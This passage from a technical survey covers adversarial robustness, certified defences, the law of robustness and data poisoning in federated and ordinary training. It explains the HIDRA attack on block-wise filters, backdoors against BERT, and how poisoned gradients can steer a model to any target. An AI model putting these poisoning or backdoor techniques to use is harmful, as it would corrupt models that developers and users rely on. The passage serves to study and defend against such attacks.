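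The factor of √2 appears because the attacker has to overturn the combined vote. The lengths of the changes to the two halves must add up to at least 2σΦ⁻¹(s), and the smallest overall change that does this is divided equally between them. With σ = 0.5 and a share of 99% in each half, the radius is 1.64 instead of 1.16. The improvement is a constant factor, so the dependence on d does not change.

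But each classifier has only half of the pixels, so its top class will usually receive a smaller share of the vote. If the top class would receive 99% of the vote on the whole image, dual smoothing gives a larger radius only if the shares on the two halves average more than about 95%. When the halves are exact copies and the boundary is flat, their shares fall to exactly this level and the gain disappears. Xia and colleagues report substantial improvements in both accuracy and certified robustness on real images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

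In 2023, Pfrommer and colleagues proposed projecting the input onto a small number of directions before smoothing it. The classifier then ignores changes of any size in all other directions. This greatly increases the volume that a certificate covers, but the guaranteed radius in the directions that are kept is still σΦ⁻¹(s). If one of these directions is overall brightness, an attacker who brightens every pixel by ε still moves the projected image by ε√d, so the projection need not improve the ℓ∞ guarantee.

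Defenders can also collect more information about the base classifier. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) describes a method that measures a second vote share, using noise from a truncated distribution. This measurement rules out some of the worst-case classifiers in the proofs above. Under certain conditions, the certified Euclidean radius can then grow like √d, which would keep the ℓ∞ budget constant. The earlier theorems still hold, because they concern certificates based on a single vote share. The method requires more computation than ordinary smoothing, which Kumari and colleagues already consider too slow for many real-time uses.

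### Certificates from Lipschitz bounds

A defender can also certify a network's predictions without noise by knowing how fast its outputs can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance t never moves the output by more than Lt. For Euclidean changes, the certified radius is the gap between the two highest class scores divided by √2·L. A network with L = 1 and a gap of 0.2 has a certified radius of 0.14. The calculation takes one pass through the network, and the guarantee holds with certainty.

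Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives an upper bound on L, but for an ordinary network this bound is usually so large that the certificates are useless. Designers therefore build networks from layers with a constant of 1. Many use orthogonal matrices, which preserve Euclidean length and so keep the bound tight. Training must also produce large gaps between scores, since a small L alone does not make the radius large.

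These restrictions long kept such networks small. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to 2 billion parameters by updating the orthogonal matrices directly and replacing convolutions with shifts of the image features. It avoided attention, the main component of transformers, because attention's Lipschitz constant is hard to control. The table compares its best results with those of BRONet, a 2025 design by Lai and colleagues, and with Cohen and colleagues' smoothing. The last column divides the radius by √d.

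| Data and method | Accuracy, unaltered | Euclidean radius | Certified accuracy | Equivalent ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 87.2% | 36/255 | 78.3% | 0.65/255 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 92.7% | 36/255 | 81.7% | 0.65/255 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 92.7% | 108/255 | 55.8% | 1.9/255 |
| ImageNet, BRONet | 52.3% | 36/255 | 40.7% | 0.09/255 |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 57.0% | 36/255 | 41.2% | 0.09/255 |
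| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 41.0% | 1 | 22.4% | 0.66/255 |
| ImageNet, smoothing (2019) | 57% | 1 | 37% | 0.66/255 |

The CIFAR-10 networks and BRONet's ImageNet network trained on extra images from a diffusion model, but LipNeXt's ImageNet networks did not. At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, the previous best Lipschitz network in Hu and colleagues' comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2%. LipNeXt improved on this considerably but was still well below smoothing's 2019 result. However, smoothing needed 100,000 noisy copies of each image and gave only a probabilistic guarantee.

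Lipschitz certificates for Euclidean changes shrink by the same factor of √d when the attacker's limit applies to each coordinate. On CIFAR-10, an attack within the common limit of 8/255 per coordinate can have a Euclidean length more than four times the largest CIFAR-10 radius in the table. On ImageNet, a certified radius of 36/255 covers a change of less than a tenth of a brightness step per coordinate when all coordinates change at once.

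## How much data and how many parameters robustness needs

LipNeXt's certificates required very large networks and, on CIFAR-10, extra training images. Ordinary classifiers can be accurate on unaltered images with much smaller networks and less data. Theorems about simple kinds of data suggest that some of this difference is unavoidable. A learner can need many more examples to be robust than to be accurate, and a model that fits noisy labels needs about d times as many parameters if its output must also change slowly with its input.

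### Learning from a single example

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared the two tasks on a pair of Gaussian classes. An input with label y, which is +1 or −1, equals yθ plus independent noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The learner does not know θ, a vector of length √d, so its coordinates are about 1 in size. The noise σ is a small constant times d^(1/4), so in high dimensions it far exceeds the signal in any one coordinate, but the d coordinates together still distinguish the classes.

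Given one example x with label y, the learner can use yx as the weights of a linear classifier. With high probability, this classifier is wrong on at most 1% of new inputs. If an attacker can change each coordinate of an input by up to ε, for some ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, the learner can instead use the average of yx over n examples as the weights. This keeps the error under attack to at most 1% if n is at least a constant times ε²√d. Any learning algorithm needs nearly this many examples, because if n is below another constant times ε²√d/log d, its expected error under attack is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, about the same as giving every input the same label.

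The extra examples reduce the error in each estimated coordinate. The average of n examples equals θ plus an error of about σ/√n per coordinate. On an unaltered input, these errors have random signs and mostly cancel, while the correct part of the weights contributes about d to the score. An attack makes the errors add up, as in the linear argument, and lowers the score by about εdσ/√n. The classifier remains accurate only if this drop is less than d, which requires n to exceed about ε²σ², where σ² is proportional to √d.

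Suppose every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, with σ = 0.6 · d^(1/4) and ε = 0.25. A classifier learned from one example has an error rate of about 0.3% at both d = 3,072 and d = 150,528. Under attack, it fails on around 40% of the smaller inputs and more than 99.9% of the larger ones. Getting the robust error below 1% takes about 4 examples at the smaller size and 12 at the larger. The number of examples only triples while √d grows sevenfold because, at these sizes, some of the examples are needed to offset ordinary noise. A classifier that used the true θ would have almost no robust error at either size, so a robust classifier exists, and a learner who doesn't know θ only lacks the data to find it.

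Schmidt and colleagues' proof of the lower bound uses a single fixed change for each class, so the attacker does not need to see the trained model.

### Structure that makes robustness easier or harder

The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the data. In another model that Schmidt and colleagues studied, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches the pattern of its class slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, while a linear classifier needs many more to be robust. But rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 before classifying erases any change smaller than 1, so robustness then needs no more examples than accuracy does.

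MNIST digits resemble this model because most of their pixels are nearly black or white. Adding a rounding step to an ordinary MNIST network made it nearly as robust as the best networks of the time at ε = 0.1. No such simple step works for CIFAR-10. Under attack, an adversarially trained network correctly classified nearly all of its CIFAR-10 training images but only 47% of test images. It classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly, so it was mostly the network's robustness that failed to generalise.

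Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, proposed that the networks are too small. They assumed a fixed distance between the two classes, which guarantees that a robust classifier exists. A ReLU network with about nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can then classify n d-dimensional training examples robustly. But low robust error on new inputs can require a number of parameters that grows exponentially with d, even if a flat boundary separates the classes.

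For example, suppose exponentially many well-separated points start on a flat surface, and each is shifted very slightly to one side or the other according to its class. The surface separates the classes perfectly, but every point is so close to it that an attacker can move the point across. A robust classifier has to bend its boundary around each point, and for most arrangements a small network cannot make that many bends.

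If the data lie on a manifold of intrinsic dimension k, the required network size grows exponentially with k instead of d. At k = 40, roughly the estimate for ImageNet, even 2^k is about a trillion. But these are worst cases, and Li and colleagues did not show that photographs are among them. They also conjecture that network size explains the gap in robustness between training and test images, but a shortage of data is a simpler possible explanation.

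### Extra images and larger networks

Some of the extra data can be unlabelled. In the Gaussian model, a classifier learned from one labelled example can label new inputs with about 99% accuracy, and averaging many of those inputs gives a good estimate of θ. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) proved that, in a simple statistical setting, a learner needs the same number of examples with or without labels, up to constant factors. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) found that, in a Gaussian model, unlabelled data make robust learning almost as easy as ordinary learning. The total number of examples still has to grow like √d, but unlabelled examples are much cheaper to collect.

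On CIFAR-10, adding unlabelled images to 4,000 labelled ones raised robust accuracy by 21.7 percentage points, more than 95% of the gain from adding the same number of labelled images. Later researchers generated their extra images. The table gives results from the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255. The numbers in a WideResNet's name are its depth and width multiplier.

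| Network | Extra training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (2020) | none | 57.14% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2020) | additional real images | 65.87% |
| PreActResNet-18 (2021) | 100 million generated | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (2021) | 100 million generated | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2021) | 100 million generated | 66.10% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 50 million generated | 70.69% |
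| WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 300 million generated | 73.71% |

The two results from 2020 come from the same study and use the same design, so extra data probably explain most of the difference of nearly 9 points. The three results from 2021 use the same training method and images, and robust accuracy rises with network size. In 2023, when better diffusion models were available, half as many images gave a better result, so image quality also matters.

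### Forecasts and current records

The returns from scale diminish. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reported that larger models did not bring proportionate gains in robustness. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict where the gains would end. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted the loss on attacked test images with a formula of the form

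A/p^α + B/n^β + E,

where n is the number of training images, E is the loss that remains at unlimited scale, and B and E depend on the quality of the images.

The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre processors. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, the last one in the table, took just over 10^21 operations to train.

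In the same study, people who were shown attacked images were also about 90% accurate. In roughly a tenth of the images, the attack had changed the picture enough that the original label no longer fitted. The usual score compares the network's answer with the original label, so it counts a network as wrong on these images even if it agrees with people. The human study was small, but it suggests that 100% accuracy is the wrong target at 8/255 for such small images.

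The forecast applies to one family of networks and one training method. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained transformers on generated images instead. Their smaller model had a third as many parameters as WideResNet-70-16 but slightly higher robust accuracy (71.31% against 70.69%). A larger transformer reached 74.97% after training for five times as long. The parameter count is therefore only a rough guide to how robust a network can be.

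That 74.97% is higher than any result in the table, but it comes from AutoAttack alone. Another network on RobustBench, which uses the MeanSparse method, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under an attack adapted to its design. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the RobustBench ranking has changed little and that its newest model dates from 2024. The most robust ImageNet network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 62.12% at the smaller limit of 4/255. It also uses MeanSparse, so an adapted attack might lower its score too.

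These networks also make more mistakes on unaltered images. The ImageNet network classifies 78.80% of them correctly, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary classifier. Part of that difference comes from the networks' different designs. When Bunzel compared ImageNet networks of the same design, the robust version was 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how large a model must be to fit its training data smoothly. Suppose that a model with p parameters fits n examples in d dimensions, and that the labels contain noise. If the model's mean squared training error is below the noise level by a fixed amount, it must have fitted some of the noise. Its Lipschitz constant is then at least about

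√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. The formula assumes that inputs have a typical length of 1.

A model with about n parameters can generally fit n examples, but its Lipschitz constant is then at least about √d. When d = 3,072, this is about 55, so the output can go from −1 to 1, its full range, over a distance of about 0.04. Keeping the Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about nd parameters. By this law, robustness is a reason for networks to have many more parameters than training examples.

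The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Small changes to the parameters change the model's output only moderately, and the parameters are not enormous.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do.
- The labels contain some noise that the inputs cannot predict.

To sketch the proof, suppose that the labels are random, half of them +1 and half −1, and fix one function with Lipschitz constant L before drawing the data. By isoperimetry, a smooth function stays close to its average on almost all inputs, so it cannot be near +1 on a large share of them and near −1 on another. The rarer of the two values therefore has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). To fit the data, the function must take that value on about n/2 independent examples, which has probability at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent.

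A family of N functions gives the learner N chances, so the probability that any of them fits is at most N · exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains infinitely many functions, but only about exp(p) of them differ noticeably, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The family therefore almost certainly contains no function that fits unless p is at least about nd/L², and rearranging this condition gives the law.

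The law is close to the best possible. Random points on a sphere are far apart, so a model can fit each one with its own smooth bump. For n points in d dimensions, storing the centre and height of every bump takes n(d + 1) parameters.

However, a large Lipschitz constant means only that the function is steep somewhere. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data even if its average squared gradient is exponentially small. The law alone therefore does not show that a typical input is easy to attack.

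### The size of nd for real images

The table calculates nd first with the input dimension and then with the estimates of intrinsic dimension that Bubeck and Sellke cite.

| Data set | Training images, n | n times input dimension | n times intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 47 million | 600,000 (dimension 10) |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 1.28 million | 190 billion | 51 million (dimension 40) |
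| ImageNet, full collection | 14 million | 2.1 trillion | 560 million (dimension 40) |

On some curved manifolds, the law provably holds with the intrinsic dimension in place of d. For real images, the right dimension to use is uncertain, partly because a smaller manifold behaves as if it had more dimensions. Bubeck and Sellke therefore used a range of 15 to 150 for the effective dimension of MNIST, which gives 1 million to 10 million parameters. In an earlier experiment on adversarial training, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. These parameter counts are closer to their estimate than to the 47 million that the input dimension gives.

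Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. The experiment measured robust accuracy on new images under ℓ∞ changes, while the law concerns training error and Euclidean distance. They also had to guess how noisy the labels were.

For ImageNet, they estimated that a robust model would need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, while the largest robustly trained networks had at most about a billion. They suggested that good robust models might be missing only because nobody had trained a large enough network. But their estimate uses the full collection of 14 million images. Robust networks usually train on the version with 1,000 classes, which reduces the estimate by a factor of 11.

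Having more than nd parameters is also not enough for robustness. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, nd is 154 million. WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million parameters, yet it reached 57.14% robust accuracy when trained without extra data.

### Extensions to classifiers and other data

A classifier's output jumps from one label to another, so it has no useful Lipschitz constant. In *The Price of Robustness* (March 2026), von Berg, Fono and colleagues replaced this constant with class stability, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They proved that if a classifier fits its training data better than the noise should allow, its class stability is at most about √(p/(nd)) when p is at least n. High stability therefore again requires about nd parameters. Because class stability is an average, this result covers typical inputs, unlike the original law.

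The theorem assumes isoperimetry and a finite set of possible classifiers, and the logarithm of the number of classifiers takes the place of p. For continuous parameters, von Berg and colleagues proved a similar result about the average gap between scores, divided by the Lipschitz constant of the score function. The concentration theorems imply that a useful classifier can have high stability only if the classes occupy separate regions. The proof extends to mixtures of distributions that allow this separation.

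In experiments, they trained networks of different widths to at least 99% training accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then used attacks of increasing size to estimate the distance to the boundary. Stability rose with width and then levelled off, as did test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the largest fully connected network had eight hidden layers of 2,048 units, or about 36 million parameters. That is less than a quarter of nd, so the experiments support the trend but do not test the predicted threshold. These networks also classified poorly, with test accuracy around 50%.

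The factor of d in the law comes from assuming isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and obtains a bound of only about √(n/p) for general bounded data. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) studies an intermediate case, in which large deviations are rare but less so than for a Gaussian. The original bound still holds in this case if p, times a logarithmic factor, is at most 61n. For much larger models, the bound weakens to about n√d/p, which implies only that smooth fitting needs about n√d parameters. For MNIST, this is 1.7 million instead of 47 million.

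### When more parameters reduce robustness

Hassani and Javanmard (2022) found in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* that larger models can be less robust. They studied random-feature models, which are networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay fixed at their random starting values, so training adjusts only the p output-layer weights. The inputs are Gaussian, and the target is a linear function of the input plus noise. The model is trained against input changes of Euclidean length up to ε.

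Hassani and Javanmard derived an exact formula for the robust error on new inputs as n, d and p grow in proportion, and simulations with d = 100 and n = 300 closely matched it. The error was lowest for infinitely large models when there was no attacker, but a strong enough attacker moved the minimum to a p smaller than n. In the settings with three examples per dimension and ε of at least 1, the trained model did worse at every size than a model that always predicts zero. An attacker this strong can shift the true linear function by as much as it typically varies between inputs, so always predicting zero is a reasonable defence.

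This does not contradict the law of robustness, which applies only to models that fit the noise in their training labels. A small model that does not fit the noise can be smooth with far fewer than nd parameters, and Hassani and Javanmard note that robust training may favour such models. Their analysis also keeps the number of parameters p proportional to n, so as d grows, every model they consider has far fewer than nd parameters.

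Robustness also depends on the type of model. Peter cites a 2023 study by Bombari and colleagues in which random-feature models remained fragile at every size, but certain networks in the lazy-training regime became robust once p reached about nd, which is consistent with the law.

A defender can also stop training before the model fits the noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that this avoids the law's requirement, and that a 2020 study had found that early stopping helps in adversarial training. Stopping early may also matter when an attacker has corrupted some of the labels, since a model with enough parameters to fit random noise can fit those labels too.

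## Poisoned training and the number of parameters

Training a model involves averaging vectors many thousands of times. Each vector has p coordinates, one for each parameter. In ordinary training, each vector is the gradient of the loss on one example, and the average over a batch determines how the parameters change. In federated learning, participants train on their own data and send updates to a server, which averages them. An attacker who controls a fraction ρ of the vectors can move a plain average anywhere. Even one vector is enough, because nothing limits its length. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits how far an attacker who controls a minority of the vectors can shift the result. For the simplest rules, this limit grows with the number of parameters.

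### Averaging one coordinate at a time

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value in each coordinate. The trimmed mean discards the most extreme values in each coordinate and averages the rest. Suppose 20 of 100 participants are hostile and the honest values in each coordinate are Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If all 20 send huge positive values, 50 of the 80 honest values fall below the median of the 100, which puts that median 0.32σ above the honest mean.

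That error is modest in one coordinate, but the attacker can cause it in all p coordinates, which gives a total error with a Euclidean length of 0.32σ√p. With a million parameters, this is about 320σ, 1,000 times the error in a model with one parameter.

The same growth holds more generally. In *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* ("Byzantine" describes participants who may send anything), Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023) explain that if we know only that the honest values have bounded variance, an attacker can shift each coordinate by an amount proportional to √ρ. The total shift, which they call the bias, is of order √(ρp). The best known limit on the bias of the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, grows at the same rate.

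### Filtering along the direction of greatest variance

A defender can remove the factor of √p by examining all directions together. To move the average by b in some direction, a share ρ of the vectors must lie about b/ρ away from the rest in that direction, which adds about ρ(b/ρ)², or b²/ρ, to the variance in that direction. If the defender limits the variance in every direction to a fixed multiple of σ², the variance without poisoning, then b is at most a constant times σ√ρ, whatever p is.

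The defender therefore finds the direction in which the vectors vary most. If the variance in that direction is below the threshold, the defender averages the vectors. Otherwise, the defender removes the vectors that lie farthest out, or gives them less weight, and then repeats the search, because the attacker may have placed vectors in several directions. Published thresholds range from about 4.5 to 9 times the honest variance, so the defender needs an estimate of that variance. With a lower threshold, the defender would remove many honest vectors.

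The table compares the shift an attacker can cause when ρ is 0.2 and the honest coordinates are independent Gaussians. It assumes a threshold of 4.5 times the honest variance and enough vectors to measure the variance accurately. The attacker places every hostile vector 4.8σ from the honest mean, which keeps the measured variance just under the threshold.

| Parameters | Coordinate-wise median | Filtering in blocks of 1,000 coordinates | Filtering the whole vector |
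|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10σ | 0.96σ | 0.96σ |
| 1 million | 320σ | 30σ | 0.96σ |
| 1 billion | 10,000σ | 960σ | 0.96σ |

The last column depends on having more vectors than parameters, which is rare in practice. With only 100 vectors and a million parameters, the greatest variance among honest Gaussian vectors is about 10,000σ², because a small sample varies a great deal in the few directions it spans. A filter that keeps these honest vectors must also allow a shift of around 100σ. That is still less than the median allows, and about as large as the ordinary sampling error in an average of 100 such vectors. The guarantee can therefore depend on p indirectly, through the honest variance.

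### HIDRA

Filtering the whole vector can take a lot of computation because the standard exact method for finding the direction of greatest variance takes time proportional to p³. Choudhary and colleagues estimate 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 coordinates. With the same scaling, one round of filtering for a network with 1.7 million parameters would take about 23 years. Practical versions of the defence therefore split each vector into blocks of 1,000 coordinates and filter each block separately.

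Choudhary and colleagues designed an attack, HIDRA, that exploits this shortcut. In every block, the attacker computes the average honest update and sends identical vectors that point the opposite way, as far out as the threshold allows. No block looks suspicious, so the filter removes nothing. The shifts in different blocks are perpendicular, so with c blocks the combined shift is √c times as long as the shift in one. Since c is p/1,000, the bias again grows like √p, though it is smaller than the coordinate-wise median's by a constant factor. For the network with 1.7 million parameters, √c is about 41, while √p is about 1,300.

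Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack on small image classifiers trained by 100 participants, of whom 20 were hostile. The measured bias closely matched their formula. With one of the two filters they tried, accuracy fell from 94% to 7% on MNIST. It fell by 70 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and by 62 on CIFAR-10. In several cases, a model that would otherwise have exceeded 80% accuracy ended below 10%. Earlier attacks reduced accuracy by less than 5% in the same setting.

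An attacker who saw only the hostile participants' own data, and had to estimate the honest participants' average from it, still lowered accuracy by 86, 65 and 26 points on the three data sets. Attacks with fewer hostile participants often worked too. Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell by 74 points when 5% of participants were hostile, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by more than 20 points when 10% were.

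Choudhary and colleagues argue that aggregators with a dimension-free bound inherently require a lot of computation. They construct a family of inputs for which any such aggregator would also reveal the approximate direction of greatest variance, with little extra computation. A fast aggregator would therefore give a fast way to find that direction, a problem that people have studied for decades.

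This argument is weaker when there are few vectors. Choudhary and colleagues note that approximate methods take time proportional to n²p, where n is the number of vectors. In their experiments n was 100, so for the largest network n²p is about 17 billion operations, which one core can do in a few seconds. A server with 100 participants may not need to split the vectors. The difficulty is greater when both n and p are large.

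### RandEigen

Two of the same researchers later helped design a faster filter, RandEigen, described in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025). RandEigen first projects every vector onto a small number of random directions. Such a projection nearly preserves the distances between vectors (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma), and the number of directions needed grows only logarithmically with the number of vectors. With the paper's settings, the projection reduces a vector from 134 million coordinates to about 1,900.

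RandEigen then estimates the direction of greatest variance in the small space and removes vectors at random, with the farthest most likely to be removed. It stops when the greatest variance barely changes from one round to the next. The defender therefore does not need to know the variance of the honest vectors in advance, and the attacker has no fixed threshold to stay just below.

RandEigen's running time is proportional to np, apart from logarithmic factors, so it is almost the time needed to read the vectors. It was about 15 times as fast as ordinary filtering on 1,000 coordinates and more than 300 times as fast on about 9,000. In the tests on image classifiers, it took 2 to 3 seconds per training step, compared with 32 to 42 seconds for filtering in blocks.

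Lee and colleagues tested RandEigen against ten attacks by their count, including HIDRA, several backdoors, and attacks that corrupt the training data instead of the updates. The table shows accuracy under HIDRA when 20% of participants were hostile. In the sentiment task, BERT, a language model with about 134 million parameters, classifies sentences as positive or negative.

| Task | Plain average, no attack | Filtering in blocks, HIDRA | RandEigen, HIDRA |
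|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.5% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.1% | 10.1% | 76.8% |
| Sentiment | 94.5% | 43.7% | 92.7% |

RandEigen also reduced the success rate of a backdoor in BERT from 100% to 6.6%. In two attacks that poisoned the training examples directly, the success rate fell from 87% to 4.2% and from 93% to 3.1%. Without an attack, the defence lowered accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points.

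The proof covers attackers who control a fraction ρ of the vectors, where ρ is less than 1/12, and it bounds the bias on average over the algorithm's random choices. The bound is √20 · (2/ρ + 2) times the largest honest standard deviation. This multiplier rises from 116 at ρ = 1/12 to 903 at ρ = 0.01, but a smaller attacker should do less harm, so the bound is probably far from tight. In the experiments, the defence worked up to about ρ = 0.33 and failed above that.

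Lee and colleagues also say that an attack might succeed without biasing the average much at any step, in which case no filter of this kind would stop it. They say they succeeded against HIDRA partly because it is tuned to a sharp threshold. Hostile vectors designed around RandEigen's stopping rule would be a harder test.

### Steering a model to any target

Limiting the error at each step does not limit the error of the finished model. In *The poison of dimensionality*, Hoang (2024) proved that in high dimensions, attackers can choose the parameters at which training stops even though they cannot choose the aggregated gradient at each step.

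The theorem concerns linear and logistic regression, which have one parameter for each input coordinate. The training set has H honest examples and P poisoned ones, and the attacker chooses both the inputs and the labels of the poisoned examples. If the defender simply averages the gradients, one poisoned example can make training produce any model, because the attacker can construct an example with any gradient. Hoang therefore assumed that the defender combines the gradients with the geometric median, or clips them to a maximum length before averaging.

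Suppose that the honest inputs are equally likely to point in any direction and that

p ≥ 169H²/P².

If p is at least 1,024 and H is at least 6,272 · p · ln p, then for any target model, there is a set of P poisoned examples that makes the target a stationary point, where the aggregated gradient is zero. This holds with probability at least 1 − 2/p, regardless of how accurate the honest labels are.

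The attack on the geometric median is simple. For linear regression, the attacker draws inputs from the same distribution as the honest ones and labels each with the target model's prediction. All P poisoned gradients are then zero at the target model. The geometric median is also zero there if the honest gradients, each rescaled to length 1, sum to a vector of length at most P.

In high dimensions, the sum of the honest examples' gradients is small. The gradient of a linear model on one example points along the example's input, which is almost perpendicular to the direction from the attacker's target model back to the true model. Each honest example therefore pulls the model back with a strength of only about 1/√p, where p is the number of parameters, and the rest of its gradient mostly cancels against the others. An attacker can aim a poisoned example exactly, so it can offset about √p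 honest ones, or around 1,000 in a model with a million parameters.

If there are 100 honest examples for every poisoned one, the theorem applies to models with at least about 1.7 million parameters. Hoang concludes that linear models with millions of parameters are highly insecure if their training data come from the open web. But at 1.7 million parameters, the theorem as stated also requires about 1.5 × 10^11 honest examples, and therefore 1.5 billion poisoned ones. Hoang's variant for smaller data sets still requires about 7.6 × 10^10 honest examples at the same ratio.

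These numbers reflect loose constants in the proof more than the real difficulty of the attack. For linear regression with Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels, the sum of the rescaled honest gradients has a squared length of about 0.64H²/p + H. With H = 1,000,000 honest examples and P = 10,000 poisoned ones, this is below P² once the number of parameters p reaches about 6,500. The attack on the geometric median should therefore work on far smaller models and data sets than the theorem covers.

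Training would stop at a stationary point, but the theorem does not show that training always reaches it. With clipping, there is good reason to expect that it will, because the clipped gradients of these models are the gradients of a convex loss, and the target is one of its minima. A penalty on large weights can rule out targets very far from zero.

The assumption about honest inputs is a stronger limitation, because real data vary much more in some directions than in others. For neural networks, Hoang only conjectures that the threshold is multiplied by the number of classes, and expects it to be even higher in practice.

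### Training with fewer dimensions

According to the law of robustness, a model needs many parameters to fit noisy data smoothly, but Hoang's theorem suggests that a defender who expects poisoning should use fewer. Hoang tested this with linear regression on artificial data containing 5,000 honest examples. The i-th true weight was 1/√i, so each input coordinate was less informative than the one before, and the model trained on only the first k coordinates. The defender used the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean, which the theorem does not cover. The attacker sent large gradients that pushed the model away from the truth.

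As k grew, the error fell, because the model had more information, and then rose until the model was worse than one with every weight set to zero. The best k was smaller when there were more poisoned gradients. With the trimmed mean, 2 poisoned gradients among 5,002 did serious damage. For that ratio, H²/P² is about 6 million, far above the 5,000 parameters of the largest model. A model can therefore have fewer parameters than the theorem's threshold and still be unsafe.

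Hoang found the same pattern on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with networks whose first layer was random and fixed. One hostile gradient in each batch of 1,000 was enough to make the largest models perform very poorly. In all these experiments the attacker controlled gradients directly, which is easier than poisoning training examples that have to be valid images.

Reducing the dimension gives the attacker fewer directions to use, but it also discards information. In the artificial data, the defender knew which coordinates mattered most. A defender who had to learn this from poisoned data could discard the wrong ones.

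### The argument that large models cannot be secured

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) argue more broadly in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* that no large model trained on public data can be both highly accurate and secure against poisoning.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues start from the amount of data that large models need. They estimate that English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, while a billion people typing 300 words a day produce around 10^15 words in a decade. Developers who want the most accurate models therefore use text that nobody has verified, and some of it comes from hostile writers. In one of Google's language models, half of the training data came from social media conversations and 27% from web pages. Developers can reduce the amount of hostile text by checking who supplied the data, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend research on certifying data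 providers. However, they doubt that verified data alone would give the best accuracy.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues next argue that accuracy requires very large models that memorise much of their training data. They note that language models have steadily improved with size, and cite theoretical work suggesting that memorisation helps with rare cases. They accept that a smaller model could be safer, so this premise concerns how much accuracy developers would give up for security.

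They then point out that estimating the average of a set of vectors is itself a simple learning problem, so a method that could secure every learning problem would also have to secure averaging. This shows that no method works in all cases, but language modelling may not be one of the hard cases, because the structure of language might help a defender in ways that arbitrary vectors do not.

The argument rests on a mathematical limit on robust averaging when honest people disagree. Suppose that N people each send a vector of length at most Δ, and f of them are hostile. Let N − f of the vectors equal −Δu and the other f equal Δu, for some unit vector u. If the f unusual vectors are hostile, the honest average is −Δu. If they instead come from an honest minority, and f of the people who sent −Δu are hostile, the honest average differs from −Δu by 2fΔ/(N − f). The defender sees the same vectors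 in both cases, so any estimate of the honest average must be wrong by at least fΔ/(N − f) in one of them.

This limit does not include the number of parameters, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues introduce it by assuming that Δ grows like √p. With 10^12 parameters and one hostile person in 1,000, they calculate a squared error of at least 10^6, or an error of about 1,000. But Δ is then a million, so the error is 0.1% of the length of an honest vector. That percentage depends on the share of hostile people and is the same for a model of any size.

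An error of 0.1% of a typical gradient's length could still matter in training, because honest gradients may mostly cancel, leaving an average much shorter than any one of them. If the average is 1% as long as a typical gradient, the error is a tenth of the update. Whether poisoning affects larger models more therefore depends on how this cancellation changes with p, which the theorem does not address.

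The limit also depends on how much honest people disagree. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that learning can be secure if most people are honest and each provides enough data from the same distribution. They argue that language is different because people complete a phrase such as "vaccines are" in incompatible ways. This argument is strong for contested opinions, where there may be no agreed answer for a defender to recover, but weaker for grammar or arithmetic, where honest authors mostly agree. It is best read as a limit on what a model can safely learn from unverified people about matters on which honest people differ, not as proof that every capability of a large model is insecure.

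### About 250 documents

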